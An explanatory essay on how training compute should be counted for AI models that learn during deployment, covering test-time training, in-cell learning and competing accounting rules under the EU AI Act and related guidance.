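Attention normally stores two lists of numbers for every token it has read, a key and a value. To process a new token it compares that token's query, a third list, with all the stored keys. The work per token grows as the text gets longer. Some designs avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and rewriting it as they read. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the memory is itself a small neural network, and the layer rewrites it by gradient descent. The basic form, for token i, is:

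W_i = W_(i−1) − η ∇L( f(k_i; W_(i−1)), v_i )

o_i = f(q_i; W_i)

- f is the small network, and W_i stands for its weights after token i.
- k_i, v_i and q_i are the token's key, value and query.
- L measures how badly the small network predicts the value from the key, and ∇L gives the direction in which each weight would increase that error.
- η sets the size of the step.
- o_i is the output that the layer passes on, calculated with the weights it has just changed.

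Researchers call the weights that change in this way "fast weights" and the rest, which stay fixed during use, "slow weights."

Tandon and colleagues replaced the key-and-value exercise with next-token prediction, the task language models already train on. Their method, TTT-E2E, takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens or so, based on how well the model predicted them. The step changes one set of layers in the last quarter of the network, while a second set beside them stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier. Ordinary attention still covers the most recent 8,000 tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the partial backward pass adds roughly N FLOP per token to the 2N of the forward pass.

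The model's initial training prepares it to adapt as it reads. For each training text, the software runs the whole reading procedure, including the weight updates, and then adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after adapting. This requires gradients of gradients, which made training on 8,000-token texts 3.4 times slower than for a standard model.

With three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of text, TTT-E2E predicted the next token better than a model with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it kept the gist of the text and lost the details. It retrieved a number hidden in the passage 5% of the time, compared with 86% for full attention.

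Newer methods add fast weights to existing models and use a much simpler update than ordinary training does. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update one matrix in each adapted layer as the model processes text, and report better results on long texts from a four-billion-parameter model. They chose an error measure whose gradient is the product of two matrices. One holds numbers the forward pass has already computed, and the other comes from the tokens that follow. The software multiplies them and adds the result to the weights, without a backward pass. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also calculates its weight change directly from stored forward-pass results, because full gradients through every adapted layer would take a lot of computation. The usual FLOP estimates don't include a separate term for this kind of weight change.

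It is also debatable whether updating fast weights counts as training. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers that learn to predict values from keys. If such a layer works by learning, training it in the wrong direction should ruin it. They reversed the sign of every fast-weight gradient, so that each step made the layer's predictions worse, and retrained the whole model that way. The model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Taking more gradient steps on each piece of text made the layer better at predicting values but made the final results worse.

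They then proved that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten in this form:

output = q̂ × (S₀ + k̂₁v̂₁ + k̂₂v̂₂ + … )

Here S₀ is the layer's starting matrix, each later term is a contribution from one token, and the hats mark transformed versions of the query, keys and values. This is linear attention, a known alternative to ordinary attention that keeps a running total of what it has read. People don't usually call this running total a change to the model's parameters. But software that takes gradient steps and software that adds up terms can produce the same output, so a rule based on whether the developer "updates the parameters" could count the first and ignore the second.

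That proof does not cover TTT-E2E, which sends an error signal back from the end of the network and changes layers of the kind that hold a model's ordinary knowledge. Even this method can be described in more than one way. Tandon and colleagues write of compressing text into the model's weights, but they also call those weights a hidden state, the usual term for a network's working memory. In a footnote, Akyürek and colleagues distinguish their own temporary changes to a model's parameters from related work that treats a network's hidden state as parameters.

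### What lasts after the answer

If the mechanism does not settle whether a model has been trained, how long the change lasts might. In their survey of continual learning, Hou and colleagues make persistence the key distinction. A model that searches longer or samples more answers usually returns to its earlier state after the query. In what they call inference-time continual learning, the system saves a change, so that earlier inputs affect its later behaviour.

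By that criterion, the standard method of Sun and colleagues is not continual learning, because it restores the original weights after each photograph, but the online version is. The line is less clear for text. Hou and colleagues count TTT-E2E as continual learning, although each update only has to help with the rest of the same document. If influence on the next paragraph is enough, the keys and values in ordinary attention would qualify too. The criterion therefore needs to specify how far the influence must extend, such as beyond the current document, task or user.

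Developers have a reason to keep weight changes for longer. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot-control experiment in which carrying the weights forward from one video frame to the next gave a much larger improvement than resetting them. Developers can also decide whether to keep the changes after the computation is done. The developer of a system like TTT-Discover uses the same FLOP whether it deletes the adapter afterward or saves it, so a log of the training steps alone would not show which happened.

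Suppose a provider trains an adapter on a law firm's requests, saves it, and loads it whenever someone at the firm logs in. The change persists, and Hou and colleagues count attached adapters as model parameters. The model has learned for that firm but is unchanged for every other customer.

It is then unclear which computation to add up. If a provider trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains adapters for 2,000 customers with 10^21 FLOP each, it has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in all, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But the version any one customer uses reflects only 9.001 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. We can tell from an adapter's persistence that it is more than a temporary state, but not whether all 2,000 adapters belong to one model.

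It can also be hard to tell that a change has persisted. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a way for a model to keep learning while the file its developer released stays the same, bit for bit. Developers often publish models with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits. Suppose the levels near a certain weight are 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20. Every value between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.10, so the software that runs the model can use 0.13 and the weight will still round to the released value. The method calculates each weight as

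served weight = released weight + M × tanh(z)

where training adjusts z, and M is a limit that keeps the weight inside its rounding interval. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out.

The changes are kept in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. In a test on a 27-billion-parameter model, all 24 billion weights that the method was allowed to change rounded back to their original codes.

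The updated model that answers users still differs from the released one, and Liu, Lu and colleagues say that the released version's safety checks and test results do not carry over to it. Over one full series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. Each update also leaves less room for new knowledge, until the developer has to round the weights again and issue a new file.

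As the researchers point out, an ordinary adapter also leaves the released file unchanged if the developer keeps it separate. With in-cell learning, even the combined weights round back to the original. An inspector who compared only the released files would find no change in either case, and would need the weights serving users to find out whether a model had learned.

Conversely, the results of test-time training can outlast the weight changes that produced them. A developer could run TTT-Discover on 10,000 problems, delete all the adapters, and add the best solutions to the training data for its next main model.

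Parts of this arrangement already exist. SKILL0, one of the systems Hou and colleagues survey, collects reusable skills in an external library, then trains them into the model's weights. AlphaProof helped train a separate model that translated ordinary mathematics into Lean. That model produced candidate translations, and AlphaProof tried to prove that each was equivalent to an expert's version. The translations that passed were used in the model's next round of training, which helped expand its data from about 7,000 examples to 70,000. Hubert and colleagues do not report feeding the proofs from test-time practice back into AlphaProof's main network.

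The searches can take far more compute than training the next model on their solutions. At 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP per problem, the 10,000 searches would take 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If each solution is 5,000 tokens long and the next model has 100 billion active parameters, training on all of them once takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-thousandth as much. The rejected attempts contributed to the solutions, because each round of failures and partial successes shaped the adapter that generated the next round. If the searches count as training for the later model, the 10,000 solutions add about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to its total; otherwise, they add 3 × 10^19.

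## The case for counting only the computation that changes the weights

The simplest way to count a model that learns from its users is to count the updates and nothing else. Under this update-only rule, a developer adds up the forward and backward passes that calculate each change to the weights, plus the small amount of work that applies it. For a model that goes on learning after release, the total is:

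C = C₀ + 6N × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …)

- C₀ is the model's training compute at release, counted in the same way.
- N is the number of active parameters.
- T₁, T₂ and so on are the numbers of tokens the trainer processes in each update. If it uses the same example in 25 updates, it counts those tokens 25 times.

In the example of the programmer and the coding assistant, the developer counts the 6 × 10^15 FLOP of the update as training compute, but not the 2 × 10^15 FLOP that produced the answer. It also leaves out the compute used by any model that graded the answer and by any tests it ran on the new checkpoint. If the developer trains only a LoRA adapter, it counts about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N.

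Counting only the computation that changes the weights is not an especially lenient rule. With 100 million such exchanges a day and one training pass over each, the updates alone reach 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. Also counting the inference that served them would shorten this to 13 days.

### The Commission's narrow definition

The official wording closest to this view is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For a model without systemic risk, training compute means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has systemic risk, the provider has to count the cumulative compute used to train it, which the Commission interprets more broadly.

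A developer therefore can't use the narrow definition to show that its model is below 10^25 FLOP. The developer can use that definition at the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but the definition rarely matters there for learning from deployment. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Composer 2, passes 10^23 FLOP after about 520 billion training tokens, a small part of a typical pre-training run.

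The annex does not define "directly" or mention answers served to users, so applying the phrase to a deployment loop requires interpretation. The natural reading seems to leave out the pass that produces a user's answer, but other readings are possible. Heim and three co-authors use almost the same phrase in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and also count passes whose output depends on the model's current state.

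Some of the trainer's own computation is also hard to classify. To save memory, trainers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, which can add another 2N FLOP per token. The European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of their count. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also allows this in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, on the grounds that the repeated work does not make the model more capable.

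Counting a separate pass that records token probabilities before an update is more debatable. The trainer uses the pass's output to calculate the weight change, but the pass does not calculate the change itself. On a strict reading, the pass does not count and the total remains 6N. An update that produces a failed checkpoint counts if the developer continues training from that checkpoint, but not if the developer goes back to the previous version.

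### The same service with and without learning

Suppose two companies with identical models each serve the 100 million requests a day in the example, and one starts training on the answers. Both still use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day to serve their customers, and learning adds only the computation that the company doing the training performs afterwards. If served passes counted as training, that company's 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day would move from inference to training, although the serving computation had not changed. Cursor's fix for invalid tool calls had this effect on a small scale.

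This incremental-cost argument is the best reason for leaving out the served pass, but it does not fully justify the update-only rule. A company that did not train on its users' data would not need to grade the answers or test new checkpoints either, so the compute for those steps is also part of learning. Leaving out grading needs a separate argument, especially since grading can take more compute than the update itself, as it did in RLinf's experiment.

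It is also unclear why cost to the developer should matter. Lawmakers chose training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, and a model learns the same thing from an answer whether or not it was generated for a customer.

A defender of the rule can reply that the evidence linking compute to capability comes mostly from studies that counted compute this way. Heim and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those with more training compute predicted text better. Most of that compute went into pre-training, and the totals did not include the production of the training text. Counting only weight updates keeps new figures comparable with these. The reply is weaker for reinforcement learning, because Heim and colleagues also find that the link becomes more complicated after pre-training, when a small amount of training can greatly improve a particular skill.

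### Text from people and text from models

A developer that trains a model on a novel counts the passes over the text as training compute and ignores the years the novelist spent writing it. Under the update-only rule, the developer treats model-written text the same way, leaving out the computation used to generate it.

Heim and colleagues defend this treatment for reusable synthetic data, meaning material that a model generates for training and that could train other models as well. Synthetic data has three compute costs: training the model that writes it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Human writing has only the last of these. They recommend counting only the last for synthetic data too, for several reasons:

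- **Transferability.** A developer can use the same data to train entirely different models, so the computation behind it does not belong to any one of them.
- **Separation in time.** A developer can generate data, store it and train on it much later. This resembles assembling a dataset more than it resembles training.
- **Variable rejection rates.** A developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, or generate 100 and keep one. The text it keeps could be identical, but the second method takes ten times as much computation.

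They also argue that it would be unfair for a company that generates data itself to have a higher total than one that buys similar data. The buyer often couldn't find out how much compute was used to generate the data. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models what people prefer, contains answers from 17 models, and many of their developers have not disclosed how much compute they use. An auditor may not even be able to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote.

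Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation is in tension with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. They do not discuss answers served to customers, and their reasons apply much better to some kinds of learning from deployment than to others.

Counting only the computation that changes the weights works well for periodic retraining on stored conversations. These conversations differ very little from a purchased dataset, and they could train a competitor's model nearly as well.

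The fit is poor for Cursor's live loop, which depends on fresh data from the current checkpoint. Tab's suggestions would be less useful for training a different model. The CLaaS experiment shows that the need for fresh data depends on the training method, since some methods can reuse older data. Rejection rates are hardly a problem in a live loop, because each answer in the training data comes from exactly one served pass.

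### What the developer can read from its logs

A developer can calculate the update-only figure from the trainer's records alone, using the number of active parameters and the number of tokens in each update. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%.

The alternative is to estimate from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This works for a cluster used only for training. On chips that also serve customers, as Heim and colleagues point out, it gives only a combined total for training and serving. They compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Adding one served pass for every trained token raises the count from 6N to 8N, a factor of 1.33. For a loop that trains once on each answer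 it uses, the choice of method can therefore matter as much as whether served passes are counted.

The update-only rule also prevents double counting. Each FLOP counts as either service or training, so the two totals add up to the computation the company's chips performed. If a served pass counted as both, the sum would be too high. A company might also train two models on the same answer, and the served pass would then appear in both models' totals, whereas each update belongs to one model. Double counting matters to anyone who adds figures together, such as an economist using GATE. It matters less for a legal threshold, because the regulator looks at one model at a time.

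### Microsoft's objection to tracking generated data

The most direct industry request to leave generation out of the compute count came in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page paper written while the Commission was still drafting its guidelines. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

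In the paper, Microsoft accepts training compute as an imperfect measure for now, but asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argues that this compute has "no direct connection" with what ends up in the final training mixture. Developers rarely use all of a generated dataset, and Microsoft calls it technically infeasible to work out how much compute went into the part they do use. Under the Commission's final guidelines, providers must nevertheless count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discard, when they assess whether a model poses systemic risk.

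Microsoft's argument that tracking is infeasible was about large pre-training runs, where a dataset may pass between many people before anyone trains on it. The argument is much weaker when a model learns from deployment. To train on an answer, the software has to match it with the user's reaction, so the developer already has a record of each answer it used. Multiplying the tokens in those answers by 2N gives a reasonable estimate of the compute used to serve them, as long as the developer counts each answer only once, however often the trainer reuses it. Infeasibility therefore does little to support the update-only rule here, although the incremental-cost argument still might.

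In its paper, Microsoft also objects to adding the compute of later modifications to that of the original model. A developer whose model is just below 10^25 FLOP might then avoid a minor safety fix because the extra training would take the model over the threshold. Any cumulative count, including the update-only rule, has this problem, but counting served passes as well would make each fix use up more of the remaining allowance.

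The Frontier Model Forum's guidance takes no position on this, as it doesn't address synthetic data or answers served to users. It recommends leaving discarded versions of a model out of the compute count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. An answer the developer trains on does pass information to the final model, so the same reasoning could support counting the computation that generated it.

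The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and Heim and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. These margins could justify ignoring served passes at first, but not for long if a heavily used model keeps training on its exchanges. If the model in the example had used 10^25 FLOP before release and then trained on every exchange, served passes would exceed 5% of the combined total after about three days and 20% after about 50 days.

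### When a company serves in order to learn

The argument that learning adds only the computation that changes the weights holds only if the company would have generated the same answers without any plan to learn from them. That seems true of Cursor's live loop, as Cursor describes it, but it would be false for some other designs.

Suppose the coding assistant writes 16 replies to each request, shows the programmer one, and has a grading model compare all 16 for training. At 1,000 tokens each, the 15 replies the customer didn't need take 3 × 10^15 FLOP, more than the 2 × 10^15 for the original exchange. If the trainer trains on only the best reply, the update-only total is the same as if the model had written just one.

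A developer could also let the model reason for longer than the customer's problem requires, because longer reasoning makes better training data. It could show suggestions it would normally withhold, to find out whether users want them. A company might even run a free service mainly to collect data, and then none of the forward passes that serve users would have happened if the model weren't learning from them.

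This kind of omission used to matter little. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning, which can all use a lot of compute that a narrow count leaves out. A rule that ignores generation also gives developers a reason to shift work into it, for example by generating 100 answers and training on one instead of training on many.

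A defender of the update-only rule can reply by counting the extra computation and nothing more:

extra compute = 2N × (G − G₀)

G is the number of tokens the model processed while serving users, including replies nobody saw, and G₀ is the number it would have processed if the developer had not been trying to learn. If the model generated 16 replies, the developer would add 3 × 10^15 FLOP for the 15 unseen ones but still leave out the original exchange. If the developer showed users an experimental suggestion in place of an ordinary one of the same length, it would add nothing.

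The difficulty is estimating G₀, because it describes something that did not happen. The developer would need to record how many replies the model wrote for each request, how long they were, which one the user saw and which ones went to the trainer. It would also need a dated history of the product's settings, such as the limit on reasoning length, with the reason for each change.

The estimate would be more reliable with a control group, a small random share of requests that the company handles with settings chosen purely for service. If those requests averaged 1,000 generated tokens and the rest averaged 1,400, the extra 400 tokens would take 8 × 10^13 FLOP per request, or 8 × 10^21 a day across 100 million requests. But longer reasoning often gives the customer a better answer too, so the company could reasonably make it the standard setting for everyone. The measured difference would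 then disappear, even though the company would still be doing the extra computation.

A cruder version of the rule would count every reply that no user saw. The developer would need to record only the length of each reply and whether it reached a user, and an auditor could check a sample of requests. This version would count the 15 unseen replies but not the longer reasoning, so a developer that wanted to keep its total down could put the extra computation into the replies that users see.

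## The case for counting every pass that produced the training signal

Under the contribution rule, a developer counts the updates and also the passes that produced the data or rewards behind them. In the example of the coding assistant that writes 16 replies and trains on the best, all 16 could count, including the one the programmer saw. For a model that trains on its own output, the total is:

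C = C₀ + 2N × G + 6N × T + J

- C₀ and N mean the same as in the update-only formula.
- G is the number of tokens the model processed to produce the training signal.
- T is the number of tokens in the updates.
- J is the compute used by any grading model.

Most disagreements about the rule are about G, and especially about which answers to include in it.

### What an update-only count misses

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, shows how large G can be. Before each move in a practice game, a search program explored continuations by running the neural network on many positions. The search usually found a better move than the network's own first guess, and the trainer then adjusted the network to predict the better move. Heim and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11. Generation took about 540 times as much compute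 as training, so an update-only count would include less than 0.2% of the total.

The rest is hard to count as anything but training. No customer was waiting for the moves, and the network improved because the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone.

The difference is usually smaller for language models. The figures in this table apply when all answers are the same length and the trainer uses each answer it keeps only once.

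| Answers kept | Generation, per token trained on | Update | Total | Share in an update-only count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2N | 6N | 8N | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 20N | 6N | 26N | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 200N | 6N | 206N | 3% |

To match AlphaGo Zero's ratio of generation to training, a language model would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for each one it trained on. Reusing data lowers generation's share of the compute. If the trainer uses each answer in 25 updates, as one version of the CLaaS prototype did, generation adds only 2N per token to the 150N used by the updates.

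A larger count is not always a better guide to capability. Besides the problem of varying rejection rates, Heim and colleagues point out that merging two separately trained models adds up their compute without a proportional gain in capability. They also warn that thresholds can discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but might prove useful later.

### Inputs that depend on the model's current state

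Heim and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to illustrate a test they proposed for the EU AI Act. They presume that computation counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it, because regulators cannot predict which training methods developers will invent. For a doubtful technique, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the weights of the final model?
2. Does it create "model-specific inputs that depend on the current model state"?

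If the answer to either is yes, the developer counts the computation.

The model's state matters because inputs that depend on it are difficult to reuse. A position from one of AlphaGo Zero's practice games was useful because of what the network could and could not do at that moment, and it would have been much less useful for training a different model. Heim and colleagues give other examples, such as choosing training data according to the model's current performance. They count the compute for running a frozen model that only teaches or grades the one in training, but not the compute that went into training the frozen model. They count both models' training compute when the two improve by training against each other.

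### All compute that contributes to capabilities

The European Commission takes a broader approach for models that may pose systemic risk. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", whether or not the resulting data could train another model. If it trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it counts the forward passes that generated the data, including the data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to select those 10. A provider that merges existing models, or starts from existing weights, also counts the compute that trained those weights.

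The Commission says that providers may leave out the following, though it may change the list as technology develops:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
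- training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusions for parent and auxiliary models cover only their training. A provider that uses a separate model to grade answers can leave out the grader's training, but the grading itself contributes to the weight changes and seems to count. In RLinf's version of the Tab loop, most of the total would come from grading.

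It is less clear how to treat tests of new checkpoints, which determine whether an update reaches customers. The Commission names evaluations as an example of diagnostic work, so a provider could reasonably leave these tests out of the count.

The exclusion for parent models can also leave out part of the compute used in a single search. In the earlier example, a developer runs TTT-Discover on 10,000 problems and trains its next model on the solutions. If the developer keeps the solutions private, it would count all the attempts, including the failures. But it could argue that each adapter was a parent model and leave out the adapter training, which took twice as much compute as the attempts.

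A developer could also exploit the exclusion for public data by publishing its synthetic data just before training on it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would exclude free public resources too, but suggests that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released shortly before it began work on the model, for example within six months. This loophole matters less for learning from deployment, because a company can rarely publish its customers' conversations.

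### Answers served to users

Neither Heim and colleagues nor the Commission discusses a model that trains on answers it has already given to customers, so applying their rules to that case takes some interpretation.

Tab's suggestions seem to meet the state-dependence test because Cursor trains Tab on-policy. The test doesn't depend on why the developer ran the pass, so it shouldn't matter that a programmer was waiting for the result.

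Heim and colleagues come closest to this case when they discuss techniques that use more compute to get better answers from a finished model, such as generating several answers and picking the best. They exclude this compute when the technique is used downstream, but count it when a developer builds the technique into training. In Cursor's loop, the same pass can serve a user downstream and produce training signal.

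Stored conversations are less likely to meet the test, because they are easy to reuse for other models. The CLaaS prototype, with its replay buffer, falls in between. An answer can become less specific to the model with every update, but the test's result can only be yes or no.

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider would count the passes behind both live feedback and stored conversations, regardless of the data's age. In both cases, the served answer is model-generated text that the public usually cannot access, and training on it can make later versions more capable.

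The provider might object that recital 111 of the AI Act, which the Commission cites, refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It could argue that it ran the pass to help a customer, not to enhance the model. (The words "prior to deployment" raise a separate question about updates after release.)

The best argument for counting served passes is that they produce training signal just as simulated passes do. Under either approach, Cursor would count the passes that generate Composer's simulated coding sessions. If real sessions did not count, a developer close to a threshold could lower its reported total by training less on simulated sessions and more on customers' sessions. The model would still learn from its own attempts, but its mistakes would affect real users.

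### Conflicting guidance on a model's own answers

Heim and colleagues do not treat a model's own output consistently. One of their case studies concerns Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, in several steps:

1. Other models answer a set of prompts, and so does a frozen copy of the model they are about to train.
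2. A separate model grades the answers.
3. Software pairs good answers with worse ones.
4. The frozen copy calculates how probable it would have been to write each answer.
5. The trainer uses these probabilities to update the model.

Heim and colleagues count the pass that calculates the probabilities, because its results would be useless for training a different model. But they classify all the answers as reusable data and leave out the passes that generated them, even when the answers came from the model's own frozen copy. This makes little difference for Tülu, where the passes they count come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. But if the same reasoning applied to answers served to customers, a developer would also leave out the passes that generated those answers.

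The study's annex has a similar conflict. Heim and colleagues include reinforcement learning loops in which a model's outputs determine its later training data, but they also list "inference computation for synthetic data generation" as a typical exclusion. They give three conditions for leaving computation out:

- It does not directly update the weights of the deployed model.
- Its output never enters a gradient calculation that affects that model.
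- It could happen at any time without changing the result of training.

The study does not specify whether one condition is enough or all three must hold. If one is enough, a developer could leave AlphaGo Zero's self-play out of the count, because searching for a move does not update any weights. If all three must hold, ordinary synthetic data would count, because the trainer calculates gradients from it. Either reading contradicts a conclusion elsewhere in the study.

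The most plausible way to reconcile these passages is to ask whether the data can be reused. In a more detailed note, Heim and colleagues limit the exclusion to "reusable" synthetic data. Tülu's developers could store their answers, and others could train on them later, whereas Cursor's loop depends on fresh ones. On this reading, served passes count in Cursor's loop but not in periodic retraining. That fits the study's reasoning, but a developer could still cite the list of typical exclusions to leave out served passes in both cases.

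### How much of the discarded traffic counts

The Commission's example of 100 samples describes a provider generating data for training. In a live product, "discarded data" could mean only the answers the trainer considered and rejected, or every answer it did not use. Neither the Commission nor Heim and colleagues say which.

The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples suggests which answers to count toward training compute. If the trainer scores every logged answer and keeps the best tenth, the rejected answers helped determine which ones it kept. If it picks a tenth at random, the others had no effect on the choice, and the developer did not need to log them. Answers to a customer who has opted out of training were never candidates for selection.

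*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, contains a definition that leads to a similar result. The definition uses a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the final output. A rejected answer belongs in the graph because a different version might have been good enough to keep. An answer that nobody logged normally falls outside it, since changing the answer would not have affected the update.

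The graph extends back through any model output used along the way and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. If a programmer rewrites half of a suggestion and the trainer learns from the rewritten code, the graph might stop there. If the programmer only presses Tab to accept the suggestion, the graph continues because the text hasn't changed.

Tab's negative reward for a rejected suggestion changes the weights, so the suggestion is not necessarily discarded data. When Tab shows nothing, the reward is zero, so those cases contribute nothing directly to the update. A developer following the Commission's example might still count the passes in those cases as discarded samples.

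The two approaches also differ on Cursor's fix for invalid tool calls, which turned discarded examples into training data. Following the Commission's example, Cursor would have counted the passes behind those examples as discarded data even before the fix, so the count of served passes would not have changed. Heim and colleagues let developers leave out outputs that never enter a gradient calculation, so under their approach the count would have risen when Cursor stopped filtering.

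Counting all traffic would avoid these distinctions, but the total would depend heavily on how popular the product was. A developer that trained on one answer in 1,000 would count 2,000N FLOP of serving for every 6N of updates, so a widely used model could cross a threshold after learning very little.

Casper and colleagues would count more compute than the Commission does. They would include nearly all the compute a developer uses to create the final system, even recomputation and discarded versions of the model, because developers can exploit a narrower definition. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1.

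Even this approach does not settle how much traffic to count. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them, and testing. They exclude "operations". An answer that helps a customer and later becomes training data could count as either development or operations.

They would also let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it does not make the model more capable. Heim and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities. Training a model to follow its instructions under attack, as in the CLaaS experiment, makes it both safer and more useful to the business that wrote the instructions.

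### Dividing a pass between the customer and the model

A developer that has decided which passes contributed to training still has to decide how much of each to count. Suppose the coding assistant handles 100 million requests a day, and the trainer scores every exchange and trains once on the best tenth. The updates take 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and serving takes 2 × 10^23. The developer could divide the serving compute in at least three ways.

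| Method | Serving compute counted per day | Total per day | Days to add 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, if that is serving customers | 0 | 6 × 10^22 | 167 |
| Share of traffic used in training | 2 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 | 125 |
| Full attribution of every candidate | 2 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 38 |

Full attribution is closest to the Commission's example, which has no discount for samples that were also useful for something else. But full attribution brings back the double counting that the update-only rule avoids.

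Counting only the share of traffic used in training is easy if the developer knows how many tokens it served and how many it trained on. This method works well if the trainer chooses answers at random. But if the trainer picks the best answers, the method leaves out the rejected candidates, even though the Commission counts discarded samples.

Classifying compute by its main purpose has a precedent in company accounts. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic divided an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year between research and serving customers and estimated that serving accounted for less than a third. Epoch AI used press reports to make a similar division for 2025, treating $4.1 billion of reported training costs as research compute. It estimated inference costs at $2.7 billion, because a 40% gross margin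 on $4.5 billion of revenue leaves 60% for the cost of serving customers.

In these accounts, identical computation can fall into different categories. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, count synthetic data generation as research and development, along with experiments and unreleased models. A coding session that a company generates to train its model is therefore a research cost, but if a customer pays for the same session, it would normally be a serving cost, even if the company later trains on it. That distinction is useful to investors, who want to know whether customers cover the cost of serving them, but not necessarily to a regulator using compute to estimate a model's capabilities.

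Dividing compute by purpose would at least count every served pass as training when a company runs a free service mainly to collect training data. But the company knows its reasons better than any regulator does, and it could describe the service as a way to attract customers.

Casper and colleagues propose making such choices visible through itemised reports modelled on financial reporting. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimates or exemptions. They do not discuss how to divide a pass that serves two purposes, but a developer could give served passes their own entry. The entry would list the number of tokens served, the number considered for training, the number trained on and the number of active parameters. A regulator could then calculate the total under each method, whichever the developer had chosen.

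## The case for stopping the count at release

Under the release cut-off rule, a developer stops counting a model's training compute when it deploys the model. In the update-only formula, the total stays at C₀ no matter how many updates follow. The rule determines only when to stop counting, so the developer still needs another rule to decide what to count before release.

The basis for a cut-off at release is *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, which says that cumulative training compute includes the computation used for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. On a literal reading, a developer could exclude the compute for every update it makes to a coding assistant that customers are already using, though the recital does not mention models that learn from their users.

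### A final figure before anyone uses the model

The best argument for a cut-off is that the thresholds are meant to give regulators early warning. Heim and colleagues point out that AI can cause severe or irreversible harm once it is in use, so regulators need something they can measure beforehand, such as training compute. Ending the count at release gives the regulator the final figure while there is still time to ask for tests or safeguards. If the count continued and a model crossed the threshold six months later, the warning would come when many people were already using it.

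A final figure is also easier to rely on. The coding assistant's updates take 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so any published running total would soon be out of date. The model could enter the systemic-risk class on a day when its updates barely changed what it can do. Heim and colleagues note that developers need predictable rules because they may plan products several years ahead. Businesses that build on someone else's model need them for the same reason.

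A cut-off at release would also avoid some of the hardest questions about what training is. Because everything after release would count as use, the developer would not need to decide whether fast weights are parameters or how to divide a served pass between the customer and the trainer. These questions would arise again only if the developer used the results in a later model with its own release date.

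Heim and colleagues offer some further support, since they exclude from developer thresholds inference techniques that other people adopt downstream. But this exclusion depends on who does the computation and what it changes, not on when it happens. A developer that updates its own model after release changes the weights, and Heim and colleagues count computation that directly updates the weights of the "final deployed model". They do not explain which version is final when a new one appears every five hours.

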